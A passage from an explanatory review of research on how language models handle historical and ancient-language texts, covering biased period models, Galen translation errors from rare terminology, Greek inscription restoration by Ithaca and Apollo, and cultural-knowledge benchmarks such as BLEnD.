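| 1900–1949 | +1.01 | +0.59 | +0.20 |
| 1950–2000 | +0.81 | +0.21 | −0.52 |

All six models gave estimates that were too cold for the centuries before 1800, and most gave estimates that were too warm for later periods, although the paper's subtitle is *LLMs Overestimate Historical Warmth*. Across the whole sample, the error shifted towards warmth by 0.13 to 0.34 index points per century, depending on the model. A chart of Gemini's estimates would show about 1.3 points of warming between the sixteenth century and the early twentieth that isn't in the established index.

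The date explained only 1–5% of the variation in errors. On twentieth-century quotations, Gemini was wrong by 1.72 points on average. For example, it rated a report of an ice jam in January 1942 at +2.5, when the correct value was −3. A simple statistical program based on word frequencies had an average error of 0.90. Giving Gemini three similar examples with their correct values reduced its error to 1.44.

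Creanga and Dinu suggest that models apply present-day expectations to old texts. When they deleted years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" and retested four of the models, the trend hardly changed. But the old spelling remained, such as "schney" for "Schnee" (snow), so a model could still estimate roughly how old a text was. If it also associated earlier centuries with colder weather, it could make the same errors. The sources also changed over time, from chronicles to newspapers, and the quotations from after 1900, unlike the earlier ones, weren't balanced between cold and warm months.

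Larger models can also misread old texts, including on subjects other than weather. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to label emotion and irony in paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books. The model's labels often differed from those of careful human readers, and a close reading traced the differences to misunderstood context and rhetoric.

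### Whose past survives in print

A model trained on old books learns from the people who could publish them. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) object that talkie-1930 presents the views of a mostly white, male elite as the voice of 1930. Asked whether it would let a black professor teach its child, the model said no and recommended segregation. A casual user might think everyone believed this at the time. Polay, Farr and Jack also point out that much was never printed, that much of what was printed hasn't been digitised, and that most digitised handwriting hasn't been transcribed.

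In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, Thierry Poibeau argues more generally that these models reflect the structure of surviving archives and don't simulate past minds or populations. He distinguishes between claims about texts, public discourse and what a population thought. A model trained on newspapers might support a claim about how newspapers described strikes, but it would be much weaker evidence of what the strikers believed.

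Supporters of historical models largely accept that the record is biased. Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, by the makers of the Ranke-4B models, acknowledges that such models may reproduce colonial hierarchies. It says they could still be used to explore how history might have gone differently, as economic historians already do with simpler models. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), people talked with either a 1930 model or a modern one. The paper argues that the older model need not represent the population of 1930, because the experiment compares two models. This answers the objection for that experiment, but not for a chatbot offered to the public as a voice from the past.

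Breen proposes using different sources, such as court testimony, parish registers and probate inventories, which record people who never published anything. This would widen the range of people represented, although clerks and officials wrote many of these documents and chose what to include.

A cutoff also removes later scholarship. Polay and colleagues note that historians have reconstructed the lives of enslaved people from colonial ledgers, and Indigenous histories from oral traditions. A general-purpose model can learn from this work, but a model whose training data stops in 1930 misses most of it. The general-purpose model may be the better choice for a question about how enslaved families lived, even if its prose sounds too modern.

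## Translating the physician Galen from Ancient Greek

A model translating a passage is given the text, so it doesn't need to remember what the author wrote, but it does need to know what the words mean. It may also have learned from a published translation of the same passage. In *Terminology Rarity Predicts Catastrophic Failure in LLM Translation of Low-Resource Ancient Languages*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) tested Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on two works by the Greek physician Galen of Pergamum (about AD 129–216).

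*On Mixtures* sets out Galen's theory of how hot, cold, wet and dry combine in the body. English translations of it came out in 2018 and 2020. *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds* is a treatise on compound drugs, and no one has translated all of it into English.

This makes the pair a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers created the difference between the texts. The author, language and period are the same. If models do well on *On Mixtures* only because they learned from the English versions, they should do worse on the drug treatise, where they must rely on their knowledge of Greek. The comparison is imperfect because models may have learned from the Latin translation printed with the Greek in the drug treatise's only edition, from the 1820s.

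The researchers took ten passages of about 220 words from each work and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. They instructed each model to act as a classical philologist, preserve technical terms and provide only the translation, which left little opportunity for it to flag words it couldn't identify.

### How the experts marked the translations

At least two specialists compared each translation with the Greek, without knowing which model had produced it. The team then met and agreed on every error. They looked for wrong or inconsistent technical terms and for inaccuracies such as omissions and mistranslations, but ignored style. A minor error cost 1 penalty point, a major one 5 and a critical one 25. The score is

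score = 100 − 100 × (minor + 5 × major + 25 × critical) / words.

For example, Claude's translation of the eighth drug passage had 8 minor and 9 critical errors, for a total of 233 penalty points. Its score of 21.8 implies that the team divided these points by a length of about 298 words. The Greek has only 222 words, so they evidently used the length of the English. At this length, each critical error lowers the score by about 8 points.

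Translations that scored 95 or more earned a high pass, meaning a reader could grasp Galen's main claims. Those that scored from 87 up to 95 earned a low pass, meaning they gave the gist but might mislead on substantive points. Anything lower failed. Under a stricter rule for readers who can't check the Greek, any translation with a critical error failed.

### Two passages that every model failed

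The table gives average scores, with the total number of critical errors in brackets.

| Model | *On Mixtures* | Drug treatise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1 (1) | 83.4 (15) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2 (0) | 81.2 (18) |
| GPT-5 | 92.3 (4) | 74.9 (24) |
| All three | 95.2 (5) | 79.9 (57) |

Under the ordinary rule, 97% of the translations of *On Mixtures* passed, compared with 63% for the drug treatise. Under the stricter rule, 87% and 43% passed. Zainaldin and colleagues describe the quality of the *On Mixtures* translations as approaching expert level, but they didn't mark any human translations the same way, so the study can't show how close the models came to that level.

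Most of the difference between the works comes from passages 8 and 10. Without them, the average for the drug treatise rises to 91.4. On passage 8, Gemini scored 65.8, Claude 21.8 and GPT-5 0. On passage 10, Claude scored 54.2, GPT-5 36.0 and Gemini 25.2. A reader who chose Gemini for its high average would still have had a very bad translation of passage 10.

A set of translations can have a high average score and still include some with serious mistakes. Even without the three worst passages (3, 8 and 10), 8 of the remaining 21 translations contained a critical error. For *On Mixtures*, 4 of the 30 translations did.

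### Minerals, plants and a missing herb

Passage 8 contains many drug ingredients, some of which are difficult for anyone to translate. *Chalkanthos* and *chalkitis* are copper compounds, but scholars disagree about which ones. Other ingredients have a modern English lookalike with a different meaning. *Sandarache* usually means realgar, a red arsenic mineral, whereas English "sandarac" is a tree resin. A translator who copied the word into English letters would have put the wrong substance in the recipe.

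Many of the terms that the models got wrong in the treatise are easy for a specialist, such as *elelisphakos* (sage), *oisypos* (the grease from unwashed wool) and *chartes* (papyrus). The models gave wrong or partly wrong translations of such terms, or left the Greek word in English letters without explaining it. A wrong plant name is harder for the reader to notice than an unexplained Greek word, which at least shows that something is missing.

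Of the 57 critical errors in the drug treatise, 20 were about minerals, 15 about plant names and 7 about drug properties. The models had no such trouble with common technical words, such as *krasis* ("mixture") and *dynamis* ("capacity").

An earlier trial shows that a fluent translation can omit an ingredient. Coughlin (2023), in *Poetic Adventures in ChatGPT 3 Translation*, gave ChatGPT a recipe in verse from the same treatise, a few chapters before passage 8. The Greek praises a plaster as the only one to contain Cretan dittany, a medicinal herb. The English verse from the exchange reads "Called Cretan plaster, its virtues well-spun" and omits the herb. That version of ChatGPT is long obsolete, and the need for a rhyme may have contributed to the error.

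### Counting rare words

To measure how unusual each passage's vocabulary was, the researchers used software to reduce every word to its dictionary form. They then looked up how often each form appeared in the Diorisis corpus, a collection of 10 million words of mostly literary Greek from Homer to the fifth century AD. A word counted as rare if it appeared fewer than 50 times or not at all.

The researchers use Diorisis as a stand-in for the Greek in the models' training data, which is unpublished. They expect that Greek to be mainly literary, like Diorisis, because the large free collections are mainly literary. According to the CLLG, a project to build an open collection of ancient Greek texts, the dominant collection is proprietary and the free ones are still incomplete.

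About 14% of the words in *On Mixtures* were rare, compared with 23.5% in the drug treatise. In passages 8 and 10, the share was 40% or more. Across the ten drug passages, average scores fell as the share of rare words rose (correlation −0.97), and a linear fit on that share accounts for 94% of the variation in scores.

That figure depends heavily on the two failed passages. When the researchers left them out, rarity accounted for 50% of the variation, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. No passage had between 24% and 39% rare words, so the study can't show where in that range translations start to fail, or whether they get worse gradually.

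The rarity counts are also noisy. The software found no match in Diorisis for 11% of the words in *On Mixtures*, which is a lot for explanatory prose checked against a corpus of 10 million words. Some of these were probably common words that the software had reduced to the wrong dictionary form.

### Whether the published translations helped

The two works differ in other ways besides whether a translation exists. *On Mixtures* is explanatory prose and has a good modern edition, while parts of the drug treatise are dense with ingredients, and its text contains copying errors that no editor has yet corrected. Any of these differences could explain the drug treatise's lower scores.

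The published results for each passage allow a fairer comparison. This table groups the drug passages by their share of rare words.

| Passages | Rare words | Average score | Critical errors per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On Mixtures*, all ten | 9–19% | 95.2 | 0.2 |
| Drug treatise, 1, 4 and 6 | 15–17% | 96.7 | 0.1 |
| Drug treatise, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 19–23% | 88.2 | 0.9 |
| Drug treatise, 8 and 10 | 40–43% | 33.8 | 7.2 |

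When the vocabulary was about as common as in *On Mixtures*, the models did just as well on passages without a published English translation. These passages had a small lead, but there were only three of them, so the difference is not meaningful. If the models had mainly been repeating English versions they remembered, they should have done clearly worse on these passages.

A published translation might still help models with difficult vocabulary. No passage of *On Mixtures* has more than 19% rare words, so the study includes no passage that is both full of rare terms and available in English. Dioscorides' catalogue of medicinal substances, which has been translated into English, could fill this gap. If models translated its plant and mineral names well, that would suggest they had learned them from the published translation.

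Rarity may not fully explain the errors either. Passages 8 and 10 have about twice as many rare words as the group above them in the table, but about eight times as many critical errors per translation. Their rare words may be more obscure, or the sentences may give fewer clues to what the words mean. In an argument about digestion, the rest of the sentence limits what an unknown word could mean, whereas in a list of ingredients it could be almost any plant or mineral.

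The models' wording gives some evidence that they had learned from the published translations. BLEU, a standard automatic score, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The models averaged 33 on *On Mixtures* and about 17 on the drug treatise. When the researchers left out passages 3, 8 and 10, the experts' scores for the two works differed by about 2 points, but BLEU was still almost twice as high for *On Mixtures*.

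This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers compared *On Mixtures* with two human translations and the drug treatise with only one, which a team member had written. A second human version gives a model's translation more chances to match. The BLEU scores were also well below what the researchers would expect from word-for-word copying.

In *Echoes of Antiquity*, Ströbel and Maier (2025) found a related pattern in older models' translations of Greek history and epic. The models tended to use common phrasings, while human translators varied more, especially in poetry. For ordinary Greek, an existing translation may therefore affect a model's wording more than its accuracy.

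### Letters on Coptic potsherds

Coptic, the last stage of the Egyptian language, is harder to translate because much less Coptic text is available. In *Assessing Large Language Models in Translating Coptic and Ancient Greek Ostraca*, Wannaz and Miyagawa (2024) tested models on four Coptic letters and four Greek ones of similar length, all written on ostraca, or pieces of broken pottery. In one of the Coptic letters, a sick man called Antonios asks Petros for money, possibly to buy medicine.

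Average BLEU scores were 31 for Greek and 6 for Coptic. Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models in both languages, scored 37 in Greek and 20 in Coptic. The researchers also saw far more hallucination in Coptic, though they didn't count it. When a Coptic letter contained a personal name, the GPT and Gemini models tended to quote the Bible. Much surviving Coptic is religious, so their training data probably contained such names far more often in scripture than in letters requesting money.

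Wannaz and Miyagawa attribute the gap to the amount of training text. They cite an estimate that digitised Coptic documents of this kind contain about 102,000 words, or 2% of the Greek total. This explanation fits the link between document counts and recall of facts. However, all four Greek letters had English translations on a public website, whereas the researchers chose Coptic letters that were unlikely to be in the training data. The comparison therefore has the same weakness as the one between Galen's two works. It also involves only eight short texts and models that are now obsolete.

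### Sanskrit questions with the source supplied

Akavarapu, Terdalkar and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization for Classical Languages in LLMs*, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and smaller versions of both on translation from Sanskrit, Greek and Latin. They mostly used sentence collections published after the models' training data ended. The Greek translations scored so much better than expected that the researchers suspected the material was already in the training data.

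Their Sanskrit questions distinguish more clearly between a model's ability to read a text and what it already remembers. The 1,501 questions cover the *Rāmāyaṇa*, an ancient epic, and a work on the medicinal substances of Ayurveda, India's traditional medicine. One asks in which illness a patient must not drink cold water (the answer is a throat complaint). The models answered first from stored knowledge, then with four passages that a search program had picked from the original Sanskrit. The table shows the percentage of exact answers when the instructions were also in Sanskrit.

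| Model | From stored knowledge | With Sanskrit passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35% | 32% |

Claude and Gemini could evidently read Sanskrit much better than one would guess from their closed-book scores. The search program found a passage containing the answer for only 607 of the questions, so a better search might have raised the scores further. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did slightly worse with the passages than without them when the instructions were in English, so supplying a source helps only if the model can read it.

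For Galen, the equivalent would be to supply dictionary entries for the rare words with the passage. Zainaldin and colleagues didn't try this, but it might prevent many errors on words such as *elelisphakos*, whose meaning is well established. It would help less with *chalkitis*, because the dictionary entries would be uncertain too.

### What a reader without Greek can check

Zainaldin and colleagues tried seven automatic quality scores, all of which work by comparing a translation with a human one. Someone who can't read Greek therefore can't use them to check a translation of a text that no one has translated before. The researchers had to write their own English version of the drug passages before they could use the scores.

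Even with a human translation available, the automatic scores were a poor substitute for the experts' marks. The best of them, BERTScore, correlated with those marks at 0.75 across all 60 translations. But nearly all of that correlation came from the drug treatise, where some translations were excellent and others terrible. On *On Mixtures*, where most translations were good, none of the seven scores correlated significantly with the experts' marks.

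| Translation | Experts | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, drug passage 8 | 0 | 73 | 6 |
| Gemini, drug passage 10 | 25 | 76 | 18 |
| GPT-5, drug passage 6 | 96 | 76 | 9 |

COMET, a program trained on human judgements of translations, gave almost the same score to a nearly perfect translation and to two that the experts had judged to be failures. BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human version, gave the nearly perfect translation only 9 out of 100 because its wording was different.

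Counting rare words is more practical because it needs only the Greek text and a large collection to check it against. It would have flagged passages 8 and 10 before anyone translated them. But passages with few rare words can still be mistranslated. Claude made a critical error in passage 4, where only 17% of the words were rare.

Readers can also compare several models, as Wannaz and Miyagawa recommend. If three translations of a recipe name three different minerals, at least two are wrong. Agreement is less informative, because models with similar training data may make the same mistake. Zainaldin and colleagues suggest telling the model to leave uncertain terms in Greek and put its best guess in brackets, as human translators of technical Greek do. They haven't tested this method, which depends on the model identifying the terms it is likely to mistranslate.

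No one appears to have published expert marks for newer models on these passages. Kurowsky's *Übersetzen von Latein und Altgriechisch mit ChatGPT* tests more recent versions of ChatGPT on passages from an earlier study, including some by Cicero and Plutarch, but focuses on how instructions change a translation. Newer models recall more rare facts, so they may well identify more of Galen's ingredients. New training material may not help much with drug recipes, though. *Ancient Greek to Modern Greek Machine Translation* (2026) introduces 132,481 pairs of matching sentences for training and testing translation systems, but they come from literary, historical and biblical texts.

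## Restoring Greek inscriptions: a specialised model against a general one

Epigraphers, the scholars who study inscriptions, often have only part of a Greek text because the stone has broken or worn away. They fill the gaps by looking for similar wording on other stones, and then try to work out where the inscription comes from and how old it is.

*Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) introduced Ithaca, a model that does only these three tasks, and only for ancient Greek. A general-purpose model can translate sentences and answer questions, which Ithaca can't, but it may be much worse at filling in six missing letters.

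### How Ithaca learns from damaged text

The training text came from a database of 178,551 transcribed inscriptions at the Packard Humanities Institute. The researchers dropped duplicates, very short texts and inscriptions without a usable date, which left 78,608 from the seventh century BC to the fifth century AD. They set aside about a tenth for testing and another tenth for choosing the best version of the model.

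This is very little text by the standards of language models, so a program altered each inscription every time it came up in training. It picked a stretch of 50 to 768 characters, hid up to half of them, deleted some words and swapped some sentences. Ithaca learned to give the hidden letters a high probability, much as a language model learns to do for the next token. Ithaca receives the text both letter by letter and word by word, with a special symbol for damaged or rare words.

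Ithaca also assigns a probability to each of 84 regions and each of 160 decades between 800 BC and AD 800. If historians date a text to 300–250 BC, the target is 20% for each of those five decades. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors,

loss = 3 × restoration + 2 × region + 1.25 × date + 0.01 × order,

where the last term comes from an extra exercise in detecting swapped sentences.

Ithaca restores a gap by starting with the letter it can predict most confidently, even if that letter is in the middle, and using it to help predict the others. It keeps many partial restorations as it goes, then lists the 20 most probable results.

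### One missing word

An Athenian inscription from about 360 BC records an alliance between Athens and the Thessalians. Ithaca's candidates for one six-letter gap included these:

| Place on the list | Word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| First | συμμαχία (*symmachia*) | Alliance |
| Lower | ἐκκλησία (*ekklesia*) | Assembly |
| Lower | προξενία (*proxenia*) | Formal tie between a city and a foreigner |

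The first is correct. All three words have eight letters in Greek and share the last two, so each would fill a six-letter gap. All three are also typical of Athenian decrees. The names "Athenians" and "Thessalians" elsewhere in the text strongly influenced the choice of "alliance".

A gap counts as correct under top-1 accuracy only if the first candidate is right, and under top-20 accuracy if any of the 20 is. The character error rate is the number of letters an editor would have to insert, delete or change, divided by the length of the gap. If Ithaca had put "assembly" first, all six letters would have been wrong, an error rate of 100%, but the gap would still have counted as correct under top-20 accuracy.

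The whole inscription is missing 378 characters. Ithaca's first choices differed from the standard edition in 45 places, and each time the edition's reading was among Ithaca's 20 candidates. The edition's restorations are conjectures, though, so this comparison measures agreement with its editors.

### Results for text, place and date

For the main test, Assael and colleagues hid one to ten letters of undamaged text, so they knew the right answer, and weighted each gap length equally.

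| | Historians alone | Ithaca alone | Historians with Ithaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character error rate | 59.6% | 26.3% | 18.3% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 25.3% | 61.8% | 71.7% |

The historians were two graduate students. They could search the training texts, and they restored about 50 gaps in two hours. Established specialists would probably do better, and the researchers don't present the figures as a contest between historians and machines.

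Ithaca named the correct region for 70.8% of inscriptions. Its dates missed the historians' ranges by 29 years on average, but the median error was 3 years, so a minority of large errors accounts for most of the average. People who used only the personal names in an inscription got 21% of the regions right and missed the dates by 144 years.

Ithaca's success at identifying where inscriptions came from is partly due to local formulas. More than 1,000 inscriptions from Delphi record the freeing of slaves in set phrases, and the most common words in the texts that Ithaca placed correctly came mainly from these inscriptions.

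The dates in the training data are scholars' estimates, so Ithaca could have learned their mistakes. To test this, the researchers retrained Ithaca without a group of disputed Athenian decrees. The database listed these decrees as earlier than 446/5 BC, but Ithaca dated them to 421 BC on average, close to the dates recent scholars prefer.

### Ithaca against GPT-5

*Ithaca Revisited* (Locaputo, Brunello and colleagues, 2026) compared Ithaca with GPT-5, whose prompt included example inscriptions found by a search program. Ithaca still did substantially better, although GPT-5 came out three years later. The examples should have given GPT-5 some of the parallels that an epigrapher would look up, so unless the search returned poor examples, a lack of parallels can't be the whole reason GPT-5 did worse.

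Locaputo and colleagues also found that Ithaca's performance varied systematically with the length and position of the gap, and with the region and subject of the inscription. In *Apollo Restore*, McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026) ran Ithaca on gaps of up to 20 letters in inscriptions from another collection. Its accuracy fell towards zero on the longer gaps, and its top-1 accuracy was only 17.8% when each gap length had equal weight.

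Long gaps don't explain all of the difference from Ithaca's original 61.8%. Even on gaps of one to ten letters, its top-20 accuracy was 43%, compared with 78% in the original test. Epigraphers who worked with some of the new texts described them as highly fragmentary, so Ithaca probably had less surviving text to work from.

Gaps at a broken edge are also a problem because Ithaca needs the number of missing letters as input and does much worse when that number isn't exact. Many Greek inscriptions have letters cut on a regular grid, which lets editors count the missing ones, but no one can count letters on a part of the stone that has broken off.

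### Adapting a general model to Greek

The Austrian Academy of Sciences is instead starting from a general-purpose model. The project began in autumn 2025 with the companies Mistral AI and Reply, according to Dolganov's *A multimodal LLM for Ancient Greek* (2026). It focuses mainly on papyri. More than a million survive in Greek, and scholars have catalogued barely 6% of them, Dolganov says in the Academy's *AI cracks the code of papyrus* (2026).

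The project's restoration model, Apollo Restore, is a version of the 24-billion-parameter model Mistral Small. The researchers trained it further on about 600 million words of Greek written between antiquity and 1900. A program hid up to 25 letters at a time. The model received the text after the gap, then the text before it, and had to generate the missing letters. Most examples included a hint about the gap's length, but some hints were deliberately wrong so that the model would learn not to depend on them.

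Apollo's top-1 accuracy was 24.8% on the inscriptions where Ithaca's was 17.8%. McGovern and colleagues also tested general-purpose models, though only on 200 gaps in papyri. This table gives top-1 accuracy on gaps of 1 to 20 letters.

| Model | Told the exact length | Not told the length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Restore | 44.7% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained on papyri | 14.7% | Can't run |
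| GPT-5.1 | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.5% | 0.0% |

McGovern and colleagues describe some of their figures as provisional, but the specialised model's lead of almost 30 points over Opus is far too large to be chance. Many papyrus texts are online, so the general-purpose models may have seen some of the answers in training, which would make their low scores more surprising.

Opus did about as well as the Llama model, a specialised system from 2024, but newer specialised models are more accurate. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger general-purpose models, which would need about three times Opus's accuracy to match Apollo.

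### What specialists made of the suggestions

Twenty papyrologists, epigraphists and philologists judged Apollo's restorations without knowing where they came from. On inscriptions, they preferred Apollo's suggestions in 58% of cases and Ithaca's in 28%.

McGovern and colleagues also report that Apollo's restorations of everyday papyri were at least as good as the published ones in 77% of cases. In most of these cases, the two were identical. Apollo's first choice matched the editor's in 63% of gaps, and the experts rated it at least as good in about 37% of the rest, which adds 14 points. The same calculation for inscriptions gives about 67%.

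A list of suggestions can help even an expert. One tax receipt from Roman Egypt is missing the name of its issuer, Germanos, although his signature survives on the same document. Only one of the four experts who tried to restore the name unaided succeeded, while both who used Apollo did.

In *AI for the ancient world* (2025), the classicist Trevor Evans is more doubtful about restoration. He discusses Aeneas, Google DeepMind's (2025) Latin successor to Ithaca, and thinks its ability to fill gaps of unknown length is probably its least useful feature, because a speculative restoration can mislead the unwary. He sees more value in its search for similar inscriptions, which gave historians a useful starting point in 90% of cases.

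### Why the specialised models win

One possible reason is that Ithaca works with letters. General-purpose models read and write tokens, and a break in the stone may destroy part of a token. In *Stoicheia*, Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026) argue that models for damaged texts should work letter by letter, as their own model, also called Stoicheia, does. It has only 405 million parameters, but it scored 74.5% on 3,000 gaps from Ithaca's test inscriptions, while Ithaca scored 63.0%.

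However, Cullhed and Thörn Cleland didn't train a matching model on tokens, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from using letters. Letter-by-letter input may help, but a model can evidently do well without it, since Apollo uses tokens and also beats Ithaca.

Ithaca's narrow training text doesn't explain much either, because its successors were trained on far more varied Greek. Stoicheia was trained first on about 361 million words, mostly from printed books, and then on inscriptions and papyri. On six newly edited inscriptions, an early version scored 62.6%, compared with 48.4% for Ithaca and 44.6% for a copy trained without the first stage.

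More training text doesn't always help, though. When McGovern and colleagues trained their model on modern Greek first, it scored 13.6% on papyri, less than half their earliest version's score. They think the later training overwrote what the model had learned.

Formulas are a better explanation, because decrees, dedications and accounts repeat fixed phrases, and a model needs the exact wording and spelling to fill a gap correctly. In a building inscription from Cyprus, the editor restored a phrase as "from their own means". Apollo listed this second, and experts also found its first suggestion, a phrase giving the year, plausible. Formulas from the wrong kind of text can cause errors. Two epigraphers noticed that Apollo favoured readings more likely in papyri. For example, it took a word for street paving to mean bedding.

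Training on the task itself probably matters most. Ithaca, Stoicheia and Apollo differ in size, training text and how they divide words, but all three learned by filling a huge number of artificial gaps. The design of these gaps had a large effect on Apollo, whose top-1 accuracy on papyri rose from 29% to 46% when the researchers added length hints, included more long gaps and gave papyri a larger share of the training text.

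### Excavated Chinese texts

Further training on ancient texts can also achieve very little. *AncientBench*, by Zhou, Shi and colleagues, contains 28,707 multiple-choice questions about early Chinese writing, much of it from excavated oracle bones, bronzes and bamboo slips. The questions cover the form, pronunciation and meaning of characters, and their use in context. All the models tested were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and are now old. Random guessing would score 25%.

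| | Form | Pronunciation | Meaning | Context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 77% | 50% | 38% | 56% | 55% |
| Qwen-14B | 53% | 32% | 64% | 55% | 51% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 43% | 30% | 66% | 57% | 49% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, further trained by Zhou and colleagues | 51% | 32% | 67% | 51% | 50% |
| Xunzi-Qwen (specialised) | 43% | 27% | 55% | 50% | 44% |
| TongGu-7B (specialised) | 34% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 36% |

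The students' scores are rough estimates, because their questionnaire had only five questions for each of the ten tasks. Two existing models specialised in ancient Chinese did worse than most of the general-purpose ones. Further training improved Yi's knowledge of the forms of characters but made it worse at using context. When the prompt included five sample questions with answers, Yi's average score was almost the same with or without the further training.

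Many excavated characters had no computer code until the researchers assigned one, so they could not have been in Yi's original training data. Apollo's base model had at least learned the Greek alphabet. Apollo's test also closely matched its training, whereas AncientBench covers ten different tasks.

### When specialising pays

In finance and medicine, general-purpose models soon overtook specialised ones. In 2023, Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT on financial documents and general text. It beat open general-purpose models of similar size on financial tasks, but GPT-4 then outscored it on most of the same tests. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model with further medical training, got about 86% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Later in 2023, GPT-4 reached 90% with elaborate prompting and no special medical training.

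These tests mostly involved answering questions and classifying text, which general-purpose models already do well. Company news and medical textbooks are also plentiful in English. Filling gaps in Greek text is a much rarer task. It also suits specialised training unusually well, because a program can hide letters to create any number of exercises, then use those letters to mark the answers without an expert.

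A specialised model still needs enough digitised text. *Towards an Armenian Epigraphic Corpus* (2026) notes that Armenian has no collection of inscriptions on the scale of the one used to train Ithaca, and no comparable model. Starting from an existing model may reduce the amount of text needed. Najem-Meyer, Kaplan and Romanello (2025) describe the usual trade-off between adapting a general model, which preserves its knowledge of language, and training from scratch, which allows tokens that suit the field.

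Computing power is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Apollo's final training ran on one machine with eight graphics processors. Stoicheia's first stage took about 42 hours on 128 processors, but adapting the result to inscriptions and papyri took about one processor-hour.

A general-purpose model is good enough for some related tasks. Ogawa (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash could efficiently convert transcriptions of Latin inscriptions into structured files, even when editors had marked the gaps in different ways. The two kinds of model could also work together. *EpiAgent* (2026) describes a system in which a language model plans and coordinates the stages of restoring an inscription. Such a system could use a specialised model like Stoicheia to fill the gaps.

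A specialised model may be worth having even if a general one becomes equally accurate. An editor who doubts a published restoration wants an alternative from a model that wasn't trained on that restoration. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland therefore released ten versions of Stoicheia for inscriptions and papyri, each trained without a different tenth of the documents, so an editor can choose one that wasn't trained on the text in question. The training data of the leading general-purpose models is unpublished, so an editor can't be sure that those models weren't trained on the text.

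## Everyday customs and contested history across countries and languages

Everyday customs can be poorly documented because few people need to write them down. A model trained on encyclopaedias may therefore be able to name a country's kings but not the time its people usually eat dinner.

*BLEnD* (2024) tests knowledge of everyday life in 16 countries and regions, including the United States, Greece, Ethiopia and northern Nigeria. Contested history poses a different problem because much has been written about it, but the writers disagree, often along national lines. A 2025 study examined whether a model's answers about disputes in Romanian history depend on the language of the question.

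### Five local people per question

Native speakers wrote the questions, which cover food, sport, family, education, work and holidays. One asks when people in a region typically have dinner. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for writing the questions and extends the benchmark to more places. The writers could not use search engines or language models, and they had to avoid yes-or-no questions and questions that invite stereotypes, such as who does the housework. Many questions are reused across countries with only the country's name changed. Except for Britain and the United States, each country has 500 questions in English and the same 500 in a local language, which makes 15,000 in total.

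Five local people answered each question, giving up to three answers each. They could also say they didn't know or that the question didn't apply to their culture, as a Bulgarian might if asked about the Mid-Autumn Festival. The researchers merged answers such as "apple" and "apples" but kept "fruit" and "mango" separate.

When local people disagreed, the researchers kept the different answers and recorded how many people gave each. Disagreement was common, with an average agreement of 3.16 out of 5. Suppose three of five people say that people eat porridge for breakfast, one says bread and one says eggs. In the multiple-choice version, porridge is correct because it has the most votes, and the wrong options come from other countries. In the short-answer version, a program checks the model's answer against the accepted local ones, allowing for differences such as accents and word endings.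 It gives no credit for similar answers, because "bread" is wrong where people eat croissants.

### From 79% for the United States to 12% for Ethiopia

The models tested in 2024 averaged 79.2% on short-answer questions for the United States and 12.2% for Ethiopia. GPT-4's largest gap between two countries was 57.3 percentage points.

Ousidhoum and colleagues later ran the same questions on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3. GPT-4.1 scored 80.2% for the United States, 35.4% for Ethiopia in Amharic and 32.4% for northern Nigeria in Hausa. Qwen3 scored 78.4% for the United States, but only 24.6% in Amharic and 10.2% in Hausa. The choice between these two models would therefore matter much more to a Hausa speaker than to an American user.

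Scores for even newer models on the original questions are hard to trust. Ousidhoum and colleagues organised a competition open to any system. One team, king001, had GPT-5.2 search a collection of documents about each region before answering. This system scored 97.8% for Ethiopia in Amharic and 100% for China in Chinese. On new questions about other places, it averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1 without search.

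Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect contamination, since the original benchmark had been public since 2024 and developers may have used it to train GPT-5 and Gemini. The published answers could also have been in the documents that king001's system searched, even if the model was never trained on them. Either way, a score near 100% on the original questions is not evidence that a model knows Ethiopian customs.

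The new questions are mostly translations or adaptations of the old ones, with new answers from people in places such as Morocco, Ireland, Japan and Ecuador. GPT-4.1's scores ranged from 85.2% for Singapore in English to 31.2% for Morocco in Arabic. That 54-point gap is close to GPT-4's on the original questions, but the countries differ, so we can't tell from this whether coverage has become more even. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since.

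Part of the gap comes from the marking. When people re-marked one team's Persian answers, the scores were 18 percentage points higher than those from the automatic program. The program had rejected correct answers because it didn't recognise some of the many forms that Persian words take. Other languages with many word forms, such as Basque, may have the same problem, while English scores are little affected.

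Multiple-choice scores hide most of the differences. GPT-4.1 got 43.4% of the English short-answer questions about Morocco right, but 84.9% of the multiple-choice ones. Its multiple-choice average across the new places was 92.7%. The wrong options come from other countries, so a model can often find the Moroccan answer by ruling out those it recognises as Japanese, Swedish or Mexican.

### When the local language helps

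The models tested in 2024 generally did better in the local language when it was one with plenty of digital text, and better in English when it wasn't. GPT-4.1's short-answer scores mostly follow the same pattern:

| Place and language | Local language | English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (Japanese) | 66.4% | 54.0% | +12.4 |
| France (French) | 78.6% | 67.4% | +11.2 |
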